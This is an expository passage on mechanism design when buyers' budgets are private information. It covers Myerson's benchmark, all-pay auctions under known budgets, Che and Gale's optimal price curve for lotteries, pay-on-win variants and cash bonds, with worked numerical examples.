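# Mechanism design when agents' budgets are private information

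## The model, and the case where budgets are known

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who know something the rule-writer does not. The rule-writer, such as a seller, auctioneer or planner, is called the principal, and the people who act under the rules are called agents. In the textbook problem, each agent privately knows how much a good is worth to them, and the principal looks for rules that make it in each agent's interest to reveal that value. The textbook problem also assumes that agents can pay any amount they are willing to pay.

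Agents often cannot pay as much as they are willing to pay. Bulatov and Severinov (2016), in *Optimal Mechanism with Budget Constraint Bidders*, relay the case of a bidder in a spectrum auction who valued the asset at $85 million, could finance only $65 million, and stopped bidding at that price. Advertisers on search engines have spending limits that senior management sets. Maskin (2000), in *Auctions, development, and privatization*, had in mind entrepreneurs in developing economies, who may have the best plan for a state asset but no functioning credit market in which to borrow the price. Such an agent has a valuation, v, which is the most it would be willing to pay if money were no obstacle, and a budget, b, which is the most it is able to pay. An agent cannot exceed a hard budget but can exceed a soft one at a cost, for instance through expensive borrowing. The models here assume hard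 budgets. A procurement auction in which the buyer has a spending limit is a different problem, because the budget belongs to the principal and the suppliers' only private information is their costs.

### Types, reports and constraints

Take one principal with one indivisible good, which is worth nothing to the principal unsold, and one or more risk-neutral agents who might buy it. An agent's type is the agent's private information, here the pair (v, b). The principal does not know anyone's type but does know how types are distributed: F(v) is the probability that a valuation is at most v, and f(v) is the density. An agent who receives the good with probability a and pays p has the utility

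u = v·a − p if p ≤ b, and u = −∞ if p > b.

An agent trades off money and the good at a constant rate for payments up to the budget. No valuation is high enough to justify paying more than that. The utility of minus infinity serves only to rule out such payments.

In a direct mechanism, each agent reports a type, and the reports determine who gets the good and who pays what. People usually bid in real sales, but the revelation principle, which economists associate with Roger Myerson, shows that a direct mechanism with honest reporting can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of an auction. Suppose an auction has an equilibrium in which each type bids in a particular way. The principal could instead ask agents for their types and place the bid that each reported type would have placed. An agent who lied would get another type's bid, which was also available in the original auction and would not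 have made the agent better off. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, with the same outcome as the original auction. This makes it possible to prove that a mechanism is optimal, because the search covers only two functions, a and p, instead of every set of rules that someone might invent.

The two functions must satisfy three kinds of constraint. A mechanism is incentive compatible, or truthful, if no agent gains by misreporting. Under the strong version, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, honesty is best whatever the others report. Under the weaker Bayesian version, honesty is best on average over the others' types, assuming the others are honest. Individual rationality means that no agent is worse off for taking part, either on average once the agent knows their own type (interim) or in every outcome (ex post). Budget feasibility similarly requires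 an agent's payment to stay within the budget, either in expectation (interim) or in every outcome (ex post).

Payment rules with the same expected payment can satisfy different constraints. Suppose an agent has a valuation of 10 and a budget of 5, and the mechanism gives them the good with probability one half for an expected payment of 4. If the agent pays 8 on winning and nothing on losing, the expected payment is within the budget, but the payment on winning is not. If the agent pays 4 whether or not they win, both the expected and actual payments are within the budget, but a loser pays 4 for nothing, which violates ex-post individual rationality. The agent's expected utility is 1 under both rules.

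The choice between interim and ex-post constraints is partly a matter of taste, and papers differ. Pai and Vohra (2011), in *Optimal Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders*, use interim constraints. They point out that using the interim budget constraint instead of the ex-post one makes no difference, because whenever the expected payment is within the budget, the principal can charge exactly that amount regardless of who wins. Carbajal and Mu'alem (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of Approximation Mechanisms under Budget Constraints*, impose the ex-post versions and let a buyer pay only on receiving the good, so the expected payment can be at most b·a, where Pai and Vohra allow b. They do so because lotteries with an entry fee are rare in real markets, since the seller could manipulate the draw. The stricter constraints generally lower the seller's expected revenue, so an optimum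 under one set need not be an optimum under the other.

### Which lies an agent can afford

Budgets are public if the principal knows them and private if only the agents do. The two cases differ only in the truth-telling constraint.

With a public budget the only thing left to lie about is the valuation. Write a(v) and p(v) for the winning probability and expected payment of an agent who reports v. Truth-telling means that for every pair of valuations v and v′,

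v·a(v) − p(v) ≥ v·a(v′) − p(v′).

The budget enters only through a separate constraint, p(v) ≤ b for all v. Since this holds for every report, an agent can afford to report any value.

With private budgets an agent of type (v, b) could pose as any type (v′, b′), provided the payment is one they can make:

v·a(v, b) − p(v, b) ≥ v·a(v′, b′) − p(v′, b′) for every (v′, b′) with p(v′, b′) ≤ b.

Because of the condition at the end, an agent can always understate their budget, since they can afford any payment that a poorer agent can, but can only sometimes overstate it. An agent with a budget of 5 can claim to have 10 if the type they imitate pays 4, but not if that type pays 9.

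The seller loses revenue when a buyer understates their budget. Suppose a single buyer values the good at 10 and has a budget of either 4 or 8. A seller who knows the budget charges that amount. If the seller does not know the budget and charges 4 or 8 according to the buyer's report, the buyer reports 4 in either case.

Mu'alem (2014), in *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets*, writes the incentive constraint in dominant strategies for public budgets, for private budgets, and for an intermediate case where budgets are private but agents cannot report more than their true budget (b′ ≤ b). Requiring a cash bond equal to the reported budget would enforce this limit. The distinction between public and private budgets also matters when several units are for sale, because the clinching auction, a well-known ascending format, adapts to budgets when they are public.

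The affordability condition makes the problem much harder to solve. Pai and Vohra write it as an indicator that multiplies the right-hand side of the constraint, equal to 1 if p(v′, b′) ≤ b and to 0 otherwise. Raising one type's payment by a cent can push it past another type's budget and remove a whole constraint, so the constraints depend on the payments the principal is choosing. Because the indicator jumps, the problem cannot be solved by differentiating and setting to zero, and Carbajal and Mu'alem note that the seller's problem cannot be written as a linear program either. When budgets are public, the indicator always equals 1 and the older methods work.

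### The benchmark without budgets

Myerson solved the problem without budgets in 1981, and everything below is a modification of that solution.

Let U(v) = v·a(v) − p(v) be the surplus of an honest agent. An agent with a slightly higher valuation v′ could report v and would then have U(v) + (v′ − v)·a(v); an agent with valuation v could likewise report v′. Neither lie may pay, so

(v′ − v)·a(v) ≤ U(v′) − U(v) ≤ (v′ − v)·a(v′).

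It follows that the winning probability cannot fall as the valuation rises, and that surplus grows at the rate a(v). If the lowest type ends with zero surplus, payments are

p(v) = v·a(v) − ∫₀ᵛ a(x) dx.

So the principal chooses only who wins, and the payments come with that choice. Averaging p(v) over the distribution and rearranging gives the expected revenue from one agent as the average of φ(v)·a(v), where

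φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

Myerson calls φ the virtual valuation. It is the revenue from selling to type v minus the extra surplus the seller must leave to agents with higher valuations. Raising type v's chance of getting the good gives each of these agents more reason to pretend to be v, and there are 1 − F(v) of them for every f(v) agents at v. If φ increases with v, the distribution is called regular, and the seller does best by giving the good to the agent with the highest valuation, provided that agent's φ is not negative.

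With one buyer, the optimal mechanism is a posted price, the p that maximises p·(1 − F(p)). With several buyers, it is an auction with a reserve price at the valuation where φ crosses zero. First-price, second-price and all-pay auctions are all optimal with a suitable reserve. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the good.

A public budget changes the one-buyer case very little. If the distribution is regular, the seller posts the lower of the unconstrained price and the budget. If it is not regular, Carbajal and Mu'alem report an earlier result that the seller needs a menu of at most two offers. The buyer picks one offer from the menu, and an offer may be a lottery, which gives a probability of receiving the good in return for a payment. Two offers are enough because any menu of lotteries is equivalent to a posted price drawn at random, and the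 buyer with the highest valuation then pays the average of the prices they accept. The budget caps that average, and the best random draw under a single cap never needs more than two prices.

### Several bidders with the same known budget

Maskin explains why an agent's payment should not depend on whether they win, even though competition makes this possible. Truth-telling determines what each type must pay on average. In a second-price auction losers pay nothing, so the payments an agent makes when they win must account for the whole average, and those payments reach the budget early. Charging the same amount win or lose makes the largest payment as small as possible.

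Maskin's example has two buyers with valuations uniform between 0 and 1 and a known budget of ¼ each. In a second-price auction, every buyer with a valuation above ¼ bids ¼, so the good is allocated at random when both valuations are above ¼. In an all-pay auction, bids rise with valuation until the valuation reaches ½, and only buyers with valuations above ½ tie. Maskin measures the result by expected surplus, the average valuation of whoever gets the good. Without budgets it would be 512/768. With them it is 458/768 in the second-price auction and 496/768 in the all-pay auction, so making the loser pay too recovers most of the lost surplus.

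The revenue result is older. Laffont and Robert (1996), in *Optimal auction with financially constrained buyers*, showed that when all bidders have the same commonly known budget b, the seller's best auction is an all-pay auction with the right reserve price. Pai and Vohra restate the solution with explicit formulas for two cutoffs, a reserve type r and a higher type c. Bidders below r never win. If no bidder is at or above c, the bidder with the highest valuation above r wins. All bidders at or above c bid exactly b, and if there are two or more of them, the winner is drawn at random. These types are pooled, meaning that they are treated identically and a higher valuation does not raise the chance of winning.

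With N bidders, a type between r and c wins with probability F(v)ᴺ⁻¹, and a pooled type wins with probability a(c) = (1 − F(c)ᴺ)/(N·(1 − F(c))). Two equations fix the cutoffs. The first says that type c spends exactly the budget:

c·a(c) − ∫ᵣᶜ F(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx = b.

The second gives the reserve type as the lowest one with

φ(r) + η/f(r) ≥ 0, where η = (1 − F(c))²/(c·f(c) + 1 − F(c)).

The term η is the shadow price of the budget, the extra revenue the seller would get from one bidder per extra unit of that bidder's money. Under truthful payments, giving a low type a better chance of winning forces the seller to charge high types less. Normally this only reduces revenue, but when high types are already paying their full budgets, it also makes room under the cap to treat them differently from one another, which offsets part of the loss. This is why η enters with a plus sign, and the reserve is therefore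 lower than it would be without budgets.

Pai and Vohra found a gap in the 1996 argument, and in Maskin's. The solution is valid only if the adjusted virtual valuation φ(v) + η/f(v) rises with v. If the density f is increasing, η/f falls as v rises, and it may fall fast enough that the sum falls too. The seller would then have to pool a band of types in the middle as well, which a plain all-pay auction does not do. Pai and Vohra therefore add the condition that the density of valuations is weakly decreasing. The paper appeared in a journal three years later as Pai and Vohra (2014), *Optimal auctions with financially constrained buyers*.

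Bulatov and Severinov reply, in a footnote, that the condition is unnecessary, and the algebra is on their side. The formula for η shows that it is never larger than 1 − F(c), hence never larger than 1 − F(v) for any v below c. The adjusted virtual valuation is v − (1 − F(v) − η)/f(v), and its slope is

2 + (1 − F(v) − η)·f′(v)/f(v)².

Because the bracket is nonnegative, an increasing density makes the slope steeper, and a decreasing density reduces the slope less than it would without a budget. Myerson's ordinary regularity condition is therefore enough for Laffont and Robert's auction to maximize revenue, without the extra assumption.

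### A tempting shortcut, and what it costs

Pai and Vohra use an example to show why it is not enough to run Myerson's auction with min(v, b) as the valuation of an agent with valuation v and budget b, even though the agent will never pay more than that amount. In their example, two bidders have a known budget of 1, and their valuations are uniform between 0 and 2.

The shortcut treats the half of bidders with valuations above 1 as if their valuations were exactly 1. The best auction for these adjusted valuations sells only to those bidders. At least one of the two bidders qualifies with probability ¾, and the auction earns 0.75. In all-pay form, each qualifying bidder pays 0.75. Nobody pays the full budget, which shows that the seller could earn more. There was no need to group a bidder with valuation 1 and one with valuation 1.01 together, because both would pay less than 1 in an ordinary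 auction.

Now the true optimum. Here F(v) = v/2 and f(v) = ½, so φ(v) = 2v − 2. A type between the cutoffs wins with probability v/2 and a pooled type with probability (1 + c/2)/2. Put into the budget equation, these give

c = 2 − r²/2.

The shadow price simplifies to η = (1 − c/2)², and the reserve condition becomes r = 1 − (1 − c/2)². Since 1 − c/2 equals r²/4, the two equations collapse into one,

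r = 1 − r⁴/16,

which has the solution r ≈ 0.949, and hence c ≈ 1.549. Bulatov and Severinov's closed form for two uniform bidders, rescaled to this range, gives the same cutoffs.

A bidder between the cutoffs pays (v² + r²)/4, which rises from about 0.45 at the reserve to about 0.83 just below c. At c, the payment jumps to 1 and the chance of winning rises from 0.775 to 0.887. Type c is indifferent between the two combinations of payment and winning probability. Each bidder pays 0.412 on average, so expected revenue is about 0.824.

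| Auction (all-pay form) | Lowest valuation that can win | Pooled valuations | Largest payment | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budgets | 1 | none | 1.25 | 0.833 |
| Every bidder treated as min(v, b) | 1 | all above 1 | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| Optimum with known budget 1 | 0.949 | above 1.549 | 1 | 0.824 |

The budget on its own reduces the seller's revenue by about one per cent, even though bidders with valuations above 1.73 would pay more than 1 without it. The shortcut reduces revenue by a further nine per cent. The exact sizes are specific to this distribution and this budget, but the direction is general, because the shortcut pools everyone whose valuation exceeds their budget, while the optimum pools only some of them. At the optimum η is about 0.05, so raising both bidders' budgets by one cent would increase the seller's revenue by roughly a tenth of a cent.

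### Known budgets that differ

When bidders have different budgets, the seller has a reason to treat them differently. Malakhov and Vohra (2005), in *Optimal Auctions for Asymmetrically Budget Constrained Bidders*, study two bidders, one with a known budget and one with no budget limit. If the unconstrained bidder could win by bidding slightly more than the other's budget, there would be little competition. In their optimal mechanism, a bid above that budget must exceed it by a fixed amount to secure the good. The seller sometimes withholds the good, or part of it, from the higher bidder.

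Bulatov and Severinov solve the problem for any number of bidders and any set of known budgets low enough to matter. The revenue-maximizing auction takes one of two forms. When the budgets are close together, all bidders share one cutoff c. Bidders compete on equal terms below the cutoff and tie above it, and the seller breaks ties with a draw weighted so that richer bidders win more often and pay more. Bulatov and Severinov call this a top auction. When the budgets are far apart, no weighting of the draw can make every bidder spend their whole budget at the same cutoff, so the seller uses a budget-handicap auction instead. Richer bidders then get a higher cutoff and a higher reserve, and at middling valuations a richer bidder is less likely to win than a poorer bidder with the same valuation. The published version, Boulatov and Severinov (2021), *Optimal and efficient mechanisms with asymmetrically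 budget constrained buyers*, finds the same two forms when the aim is to maximize surplus. For a fixed total of budgets, the seller earns most when all bidders have equal budgets.

Suppose two bidders have valuations uniform between 0 and 1 and budgets of 0.5 and 0.2. A common cutoff c would have to be about 0.543. With two uniform bidders, a top auction works only if the budgets differ by at most c·(1 − c), which is about 0.25 here. These budgets differ by 0.3, so the handicap auction applies. Its equations give the richer bidder a cutoff of 0.544 and a reserve type of 0.436, and the poorer bidder a cutoff of 0.465 and a reserve type of 0.357. At a valuation of 0.45, the poorer bidder wins with probability 0.53 and the richer with probability 0.37. Above 0.544, the richer bidder wins for certain and pays the full 0.5.

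The handicap works only if the seller knows which bidder is richer. At a valuation of 0.45, the richer bidder expects a surplus of about 0.005, but would expect about 0.045 if treated as the poorer bidder. This treatment is out of reach when budgets are public, but when they are private, the richer bidder can get it by understating their budget.

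## Exact solution for one buyer: a menu of probabilities and payments

A seller who does not know a buyer's budget can offer a menu of lotteries and let the buyer pick. Che and Gale (2000), in *The Optimal Mechanism for Selling to a Budget-Constrained Buyer*, found the best such menu for a seller who has one good and one buyer and cannot check the buyer's budget. A buyer who chooses a probability x of receiving the good pays a fixed amount for that probability, whether or not they receive the good. The same mathematics covers a divisible good, with x as the fraction sold.

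Che and Gale begin by comparing two cases. In the first, the valuation is uniform between 0 and 1 and the budget is known to be 2. The budget never matters, so the seller does best with a single price of ½, which earns ¼ on average. In the second, the valuation is known to be 2 and the budget is uniform between 0 and 1. The smaller of the two numbers has the same distribution in both cases, so a seller who looked only at that number would again charge ½ and earn ¼. The seller can earn twice as much by letting the buyer choose any probability x of getting the good and charging 2x for it. A buyer with a budget of 0.6 then pays 0.6 for a 30 per cent chance, and a buyer with any other budget also spends all of it. Average revenue is therefore the average budget, ½, which is the most any mechanism can collect.

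At a price of exactly 2x the buyer gains nothing from buying, but the result does not depend on this tie. If the seller charges 1.5x, the buyer with a budget of 0.6 gets a 40 per cent chance and a surplus of 0.2, and the seller still collects every budget, as it does at any unit price from 1 to 2. A buyer whose valuation is below the unit price buys nothing, however small the fraction on offer, while a buyer with a higher valuation but a small budget buys as much as the budget allows. The seller therefore cannot treat low budgets and low valuations as the same thing, because selling in fractions raises money only from buyers with low budgets.

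### Adding one lottery to a single price

Che and Gale (1995), in *The Optimal Mechanism for Selling to Budget-Constrained Consumers*, give a short argument that a seller can improve on any single price p that some interested buyers cannot afford. The seller keeps the price p and adds a lottery that costs t, less than p, and delivers the good with probability x, where t/x is slightly above p. Buyers who would have paid p still do, because the extra p − t they pay for the whole good is less than p per unit of extra probability, and they value each unit at p or more. Buyers with budgets between t and p, who previously bought nothing, take the lottery if their valuation is above t/x. All the money from the lottery is therefore extra.

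Suppose valuations and budgets are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A single price p sells to a share (1 − p)² of buyers, so the best price is ⅓, which earns 4/27, or about 0.148. The seller can earn more by also offering a 50% chance of getting the good for half the price, ⅙. Buyers with budgets between ⅙ and ⅓ and valuations above ⅓ take this offer, which adds ⅙ · ⅙ · ⅔ = 1/54 and raises revenue by an eighth, to ⅙. The seller could keep adding lotteries between and below these two offers, and in the limit the menu has a price for every probability.

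### Replacing any truthful mechanism with a price curve

A direct mechanism assigns a probability and a payment to every pair of valuation and budget (the buyer's type), so the seller has to choose two functions of two variables. Che and Gale prove that the seller can earn just as much by choosing one function of one variable, a curve T(x) that gives the price of receiving the good with probability x and is the same for every type. The curve starts at zero, rises, and is convex, so each further bit of probability costs at least as much as the last. The proof takes an arbitrary truthful mechanism and builds a curve that earns at least as much from every type.

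1. Look only at the buyers with the highest possible budget. They can afford every deal in the mechanism, so truth-telling requires each of them to like their own deal at least as much as any other.
2. Plot each of these buyers' deals as a point, with probability on the horizontal axis and payment on the vertical axis. Through the deal of the buyer with valuation v, draw a straight line with slope v. The line joins all the deals this buyer finds equally good, and deals below it would be better. No deal can lie below any of these lines, so each deal lies on whichever line is highest at that probability.
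3. The upper edge of a set of rising straight lines is a rising convex curve. If the mechanism left a surplus to the buyer with the lowest valuation, raise the whole curve by that surplus, so that T(0) = 0.
4. Offer T to everyone. The richest buyers are content with the same probabilities as before and pay at least as much. A poorer buyer has the same favourite point on the curve as a rich buyer with the same valuation, and takes it if the budget allows. If it does not, the buyer goes as far along the curve as they can and spends the whole budget, because on a convex curve their surplus keeps rising until the favourite point.
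5. The poorer buyer therefore pays either the whole budget or the price of the favourite point, whichever is lower. The original mechanism could not have collected more than the budget. Suppose it had collected more than the price of the favourite point. The buyer could have afforded the deal of the rich buyer with the same valuation, and the reverse, so the two deals must have given equal surplus. The poorer buyer's deal would then lie on the same straight line but further out, where the curve has already bent above the line. Some rich buyer with a higher valuation would have preferred that deal to their own, and the mechanism would not have been truthful.

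The argument relies on the seller being unable to check budgets. If two buyers paid different amounts for the same chance of getting the good, the one paying more could switch to the cheaper deal, provided that the only requirement for taking it was being able to pay its price. A seller who could make buyers prove their budgets, for example with a cash bond, could charge them different prices for the same chance, and a single curve might not be enough.

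Kojima (2004), in *The pricing mechanism to the buyer with a budget constraint*, reaches a similar reduction by a different method. The seller designs a deal for each valuation as if budgets did not exist, and Kojima then works out what happens when a buyer cannot afford the deal meant for them. If prices vary continuously, the buyer spends the whole budget on a deal meant for someone with a lower valuation. Two such buyers with equal budgets but different valuations therefore end up with the same deal, even when the menu assigns a different deal to each valuation. Because a single price is optimal without budget limits, Kojima concludes that the seller offers intermediate versions of the good solely because budgets are limited.

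### The revenue from a curve, and the best curve

Think of the good as a stack of thin slices of probability, which a buyer purchases in order. The slice at x has a price of T′(x) per unit. A buyer takes it if their valuation is at least T′(x) and their budget covers the total bill up to that point, T(x). Let g be the density of budgets, b̄ the highest budget, and F(v|b) the distribution of valuations among buyers with budget b. Adding up the slices gives the expected revenue:

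R = ∫₀¹ T′(x) · S(x) dx, where S(x) = ∫ from T(x) to b̄ of [1 − F(T′(x)|b)] g(b) db.

S(x) is the share of buyers who take the slice at x. If the price of one slice goes up slightly, revenue changes in two ways. On that slice the seller earns more from each buyer who still takes it and loses the buyers who were only just willing. On all later slices the total bill is higher as well, so some buyers run out of money sooner. At the best curve the two effects cancel:

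∫ from T(x) to b̄ of H(T′(x)|b) g(b) db = ∫ from x to 1 of T′(s)·[1 − F(T′(s)|T(s))]·g(T(s)) ds.

Here H(v|b) = 1 − F(v|b) − v·f(v|b) is the marginal revenue from raising a price v to buyers with budget b, ignoring the budget itself, and f is the density that belongs to F. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives the condition that Che and Gale state for the optimal curve:

−T″(x) · ∫ from T(x) to b̄ of H′(T′(x)|b) g(b) db = T′(x)² · f(T′(x)|T(x)) · g(T(x)).

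They assume that H falls as v rises, so H′ is negative and T″ cannot be negative. The balance of the two effects explains why the curve gets steeper. Raising the price of an early slice loses the seller sales on all the slices after it, so early slices are cheap. No slices follow the last one, so the seller prices it as if the buyers who can still pay had no budget limits.

The right-hand side of the condition is zero wherever nobody has a budget equal to T(x), so the curve is straight until the payment reaches the lowest budget, and bends after that. Let m* be the best single price for a seller who ignores budgets. If even the poorest buyer can afford m*, the seller charges m* and offers nothing else. Otherwise, part of the optimal curve is strictly convex, and some buyers get the good with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This holds even if few buyers have budgets below m*, as long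 as the density of budgets there is positive.

When marginal revenue is falling, the seller needs a menu only because the budget is uncertain. With a known budget, a single price is again optimal. *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Budget-Constrained Agents* (Chawla, Malec and Malekian, 2011) shows that without falling marginal revenue, a single price can earn only half of the optimum even when the seller knows the budget. Suppose the budget is 100 and the buyer values the good at 1 with probability 99 per cent and at 10,000 with probability 1 per cent. A price of 1 and a price of 100 each earn 1 on average. If the seller instead offers the good for certain at 100 and a 99 per cent chance of it for 0.99, expected revenue is 1.98. The buyer who values the good at 10,000 still pays 100, because the cheaper offer would save 99.01 but reduce the expected value by 100.

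### Valuations and budgets both uniform

When valuations and budgets are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the condition simplifies to 2T″(1 − T) = (T′)². It follows that (T′)²·(1 − T) is constant along the curve. The curve must also satisfy T(0) = 0 and, because marginal revenue on the last slice is zero, T′(1) = ½. Che and Gale give the solution as

T(x) = 1 − 0.143·(18.49 − 10.49x)^(2/3),

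which is the same as 1 − (1 − 0.567x)^(2/3). The constants come from one equation. If r is the square root of 1 − T(1), the two end conditions reduce to 4r³ + 3r = 4, so r ≈ 0.756. The whole good costs 1 − r² ≈ 0.428, and the first slice costs r/2 ≈ 0.378 per unit of probability.

Buyers divide into four groups:

- Those with a valuation below 0.378 buy nothing, whatever their budget. They are 38 per cent of all buyers.
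- Those with a valuation of at least ½ and a budget of at least 0.428 buy the whole good for 0.428. They are 29 per cent.
- Another 24 per cent would like to buy more than they can afford. They spend their whole budget b on a chance of 1.763·[1 − (1 − b)^(3/2)].
- The remaining 9 per cent have valuations between 0.378 and ½ and money left over. They pay 1 − 0.143/v² for a chance of 1.763 − 0.0953/v³.

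A buyer with a valuation of 0.9 and a budget of 0.2 pays 0.2 for a 50 per cent chance of getting the good. A buyer with a valuation of 0.45 and a budget of 0.8 pays 0.29 for a 72 per cent chance. The second buyer could afford the whole good, but the remaining 28 per cent costs more than 0.45 per unit of probability. Che and Gale compare valuation and budget to perfect complements. A buyer limited by both gets a larger chance only if both rise.

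The expected revenue from the curve is (1 − r⁴)/2 − r²/4, or about 0.193. The seller could instead charge a constant unit price c for any fraction. A share 1 − c of buyers would buy, each paying the lower of b and c, so revenue would be (1 − c)·(c − c²/2), which is highest at c ≈ 0.423.

| What the seller does | Revenue |
|---|---|
| One price, ⅓, for the whole good | 0.148 |
| The same, plus half a chance for ⅙ | 0.167 |
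| Constant unit price, 0.423, for any fraction | 0.1925 |
| Best curve | 0.1933 |
| Seller knows the budget and charges the lower of b and ½ | 0.208 |
| No budgets, price ½ | 0.250 |

Budgets reduce the seller's revenue by 17 per cent here even if the seller knows them, and not knowing them reduces it by a further 7 per cent. Almost all of the gain over a single price for the whole good comes from letting buyers purchase a probability of receiving it. Making the payment nonlinear in that probability adds less than half a per cent, so a seller facing this distribution would lose very little by quoting one unit price and letting buyers choose how much probability to buy.

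### Two valuations, two budgets and a falling price

A smaller example shows how a budget can affect the menu even though no buyer ends up short of money. The valuation is 2 or 5, the budget is either 4 or at least 5, and the four combinations are equally likely. A single price of 2 sells to everyone and earns 2. A price of 4 sells to the two types with the high valuation and also earns 2. A price of 5 earns only 1.25, because half of the buyers who want the good at that price cannot pay it.

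Che and Gale show that the best curve in this setting has at most one kink. It has a slope of 2 up to some probability k and a slope of 5 after that, so the whole good costs 5 − 3k. Buyers with the low valuation purchase k and pay 2k. Buyers with the high valuation purchase the whole good if they can afford it, and otherwise spend their 4. (Some of these buyers are indifferent, and a slight discount would settle the matter.) The seller's revenue depends on k as follows:

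- If k is below ⅓, the whole good costs more than 4 and revenue is 2.25 + k/4.
- If k is above ⅓, everyone with the high valuation can afford the whole good and revenue is 2.5 − k/2.

The best choice is k = ⅓. The seller offers a one-third chance for ⅔ and the whole good for 4, and earns 7/3. Budgets affect this menu even though every buyer can afford both deals and buyers seem to be sorted by valuation alone. If every budget were at least 5, the seller would charge 5, sell only to high-valuation buyers, and earn 2.5. Because a buyer's budget may be only 4, the seller lowers the price to 4, which leaves high-valuation buyers with a surplus of 1. The seller can then also offer low-valuation buyers a deal, as long as high-valuation buyers would not get a surplus of more than 1 by taking it.

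The seller can get the same result without a lottery by making the buyer wait for a lower price. Suppose the seller and the buyer discount the future at the same rate, and let t₁ be the date at which a unit of value is worth one third of what it is worth today. The seller announces a price of 4 before t₁ and 2 from t₁ on. A buyer with a valuation of 5 gets a surplus of 1 by buying now and the same surplus, (5 − 2)/3 = 1, by waiting, so may as well buy now. A buyer with a valuation of 2 waits. Buying at t₁ for 2 is worth the same to both sides as a one-third chance today for ⅔.

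Economists had usually explained falling prices by a seller's inability to commit to a price. When buyers have no budget limits, a seller who can commit does best with one price that never changes. In Che and Gale's example, a seller with full commitment has a reason to announce price cuts in advance. They point to Filene's Basement, an American discount store that marked goods down on a posted schedule according to their time on the shelves. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, though, t₁ is 22 years away, so the example fits better with goods such as seasonal clothing, whose value to the buyer falls quickly. For such goods the later price would have to fall to ⅔, because a buyer who once valued the good at 2 would by then value it at only ⅔.

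### If the buyer pays only on winning

In all of the deals above, a buyer may pay and receive nothing. Carbajal and Mu'alem rework the example with a known valuation and an unknown budget so that the buyer pays only if he receives the good. A constant unit price then no longer works. If a chance x is priced at 2x, a winner has to pay 2 however small x is, and that is more than any budget between 0 and 1.

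To sell to poor buyers, the seller has to lower the price on winning, and to stop rich buyers from taking the same deal, the seller has to attach a lower chance to it. Let the valuation be 2 as before. A chance x at a price t on winning gives a surplus of x·(2 − t). Since a richer buyer can take any deal that a poorer one can, surplus cannot fall as the budget rises. The seller would ideally sell to each buyer for certain at a price equal to their budget, which would leave a surplus of 2 − b, but this falls as the budget rises. The best the seller can do is to give everyone the same surplus, 2 − c, for some cutoff price c:

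- A buyer with a budget of at least c gets the good for certain and pays c.
- A buyer with a smaller budget b gets the good with probability (2 − c)/(2 − b) and pays b on winning.

Suppose instead that surplus rises with the budget. It then crosses the ideal level, 2 − b, at some budget. Surplus is below the ideal for smaller budgets and above it for larger ones. Giving every buyer the surplus at the crossing point therefore moves each buyer's surplus closer to the ideal and raises the revenue from each.

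Expected revenue is 2·(2 − c)·ln(2/(2 − c)) − c, which reaches its maximum of 0.426 at the cutoff c = 2·(1 − e^(−1/2)) ≈ 0.787. With payment in advance the seller could earn 0.5, so charging the buyer only on winning lowers the seller's revenue by 15 per cent here. Poor buyers do much better. A buyer with a budget of 0.2 has a 67 per cent chance of getting the good and pays 0.2 only on winning. With payment in advance, 0.2 would buy a chance of between 10 and 20 per cent, depending on the unit price.

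Carbajal and Mu'alem prove that the optimal menu in this example still contains infinitely many deals. Any finite menu has a lowest price that a winner pays, and buyers with budgets below it buy nothing. The seller can always add cheaper deals for these buyers, with chances of winning so low that no existing customer would switch. How much revenue the seller loses by using a short menu depends on how widely valuations and budgets vary.

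### Known distributions, risk neutrality and commitment

All of these solutions assume that the seller knows how valuations and budgets are distributed. Posting the entire curve, including the deals that no buyer is expected to choose, can protect the seller against a small error about budgets. In the example with two valuations and two budgets, suppose that the lower budget turns out to be 3.9 instead of 4. If the seller has posted only the two deals that buyers were expected to choose, the high-valuation buyers with that budget cannot afford the whole good and take the one-third chance instead. Revenue falls from 2.33 to 1.50, which is less than the seller would have earned by charging everyone 2. If the seller has posted the entire curve, these buyers can spend 3.9 on a 98 per cent chance, and revenue falls only to 2.31.

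Risk neutrality allows Che and Gale to replace any random payment with its average, and it makes the lines in the proof straight. A risk-averse buyer would pay less than 0.2 for a chance worth 0.2 on average, so the seller would earn less from lotteries than the formulas predict. For a divisible good, the corresponding assumption is that half of the good is worth half as much as all of it. If the second half is worth less than the first, a seller may want to vary the unit price even when buyers have no budget limits.

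The seller must also be able to keep to the announced terms. In the falling-price example, any buyer who has not bought at the start must have a valuation of 2, and the seller would like to sell to them at once for 2. If high-valuation buyers expect this, none of them will pay 4, and the price drops to 2 almost immediately. A lottery has the same weakness, since a seller who still holds the good after the draw would like to offer it again to the loser. Che and Gale noted in 1995 that a seller could also cheat by arranging for a confederate to win, and that most American states prohibited private firms from running lotteries. They described essay contests for houses, in which entrants paid around $100 and wrote about why they wanted the property, as lotteries in disguise. A seller who cannot use lotteries can divide the good by size, time or quality and apply the same curve to the parts. Because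 the curve is convex, larger portions then cost more per unit.

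## Exact solutions when buyers can be made to prove their budgets

A seller who can require proof of budgets can offer different price curves to buyers with different budgets, instead of having to offer everyone the same one. One form of proof is a cash bond, which the buyer deposits before choosing from the menu and later gets back, less the price. Another is financial disclosure, which is common in property sales. Che and Gale assume that the proof costs the seller nothing and solve for the best mechanism.

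A bond stops buyers from overstating their budgets but still lets them understate them. The truth-telling constraint for a buyer with budget b therefore covers every type (v′, b′) with b′ ≤ b, instead of every type with p(v′, b′) ≤ b. Since p(v′, b′) ≤ b′, any report that is possible with a bond is also possible without one. The bond therefore only removes constraints, so having the option to use one can never reduce the seller's revenue. The set of possible reports also no longer depends on the payments, so with finitely many types the seller's problem becomes a linear program.

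A richer buyer can always pass for a poorer one, so the richer buyer must end up with at least as much surplus as a poorer buyer with the same valuation. The seller may quote a separate price curve for each size of bond, but for any given probability of getting the good, the price cannot rise with the size of the bond, because buyers would then post a smaller one. A bond therefore lets the seller charge poorer buyers more than richer ones, but not the reverse.

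### When the poor are the keener buyers

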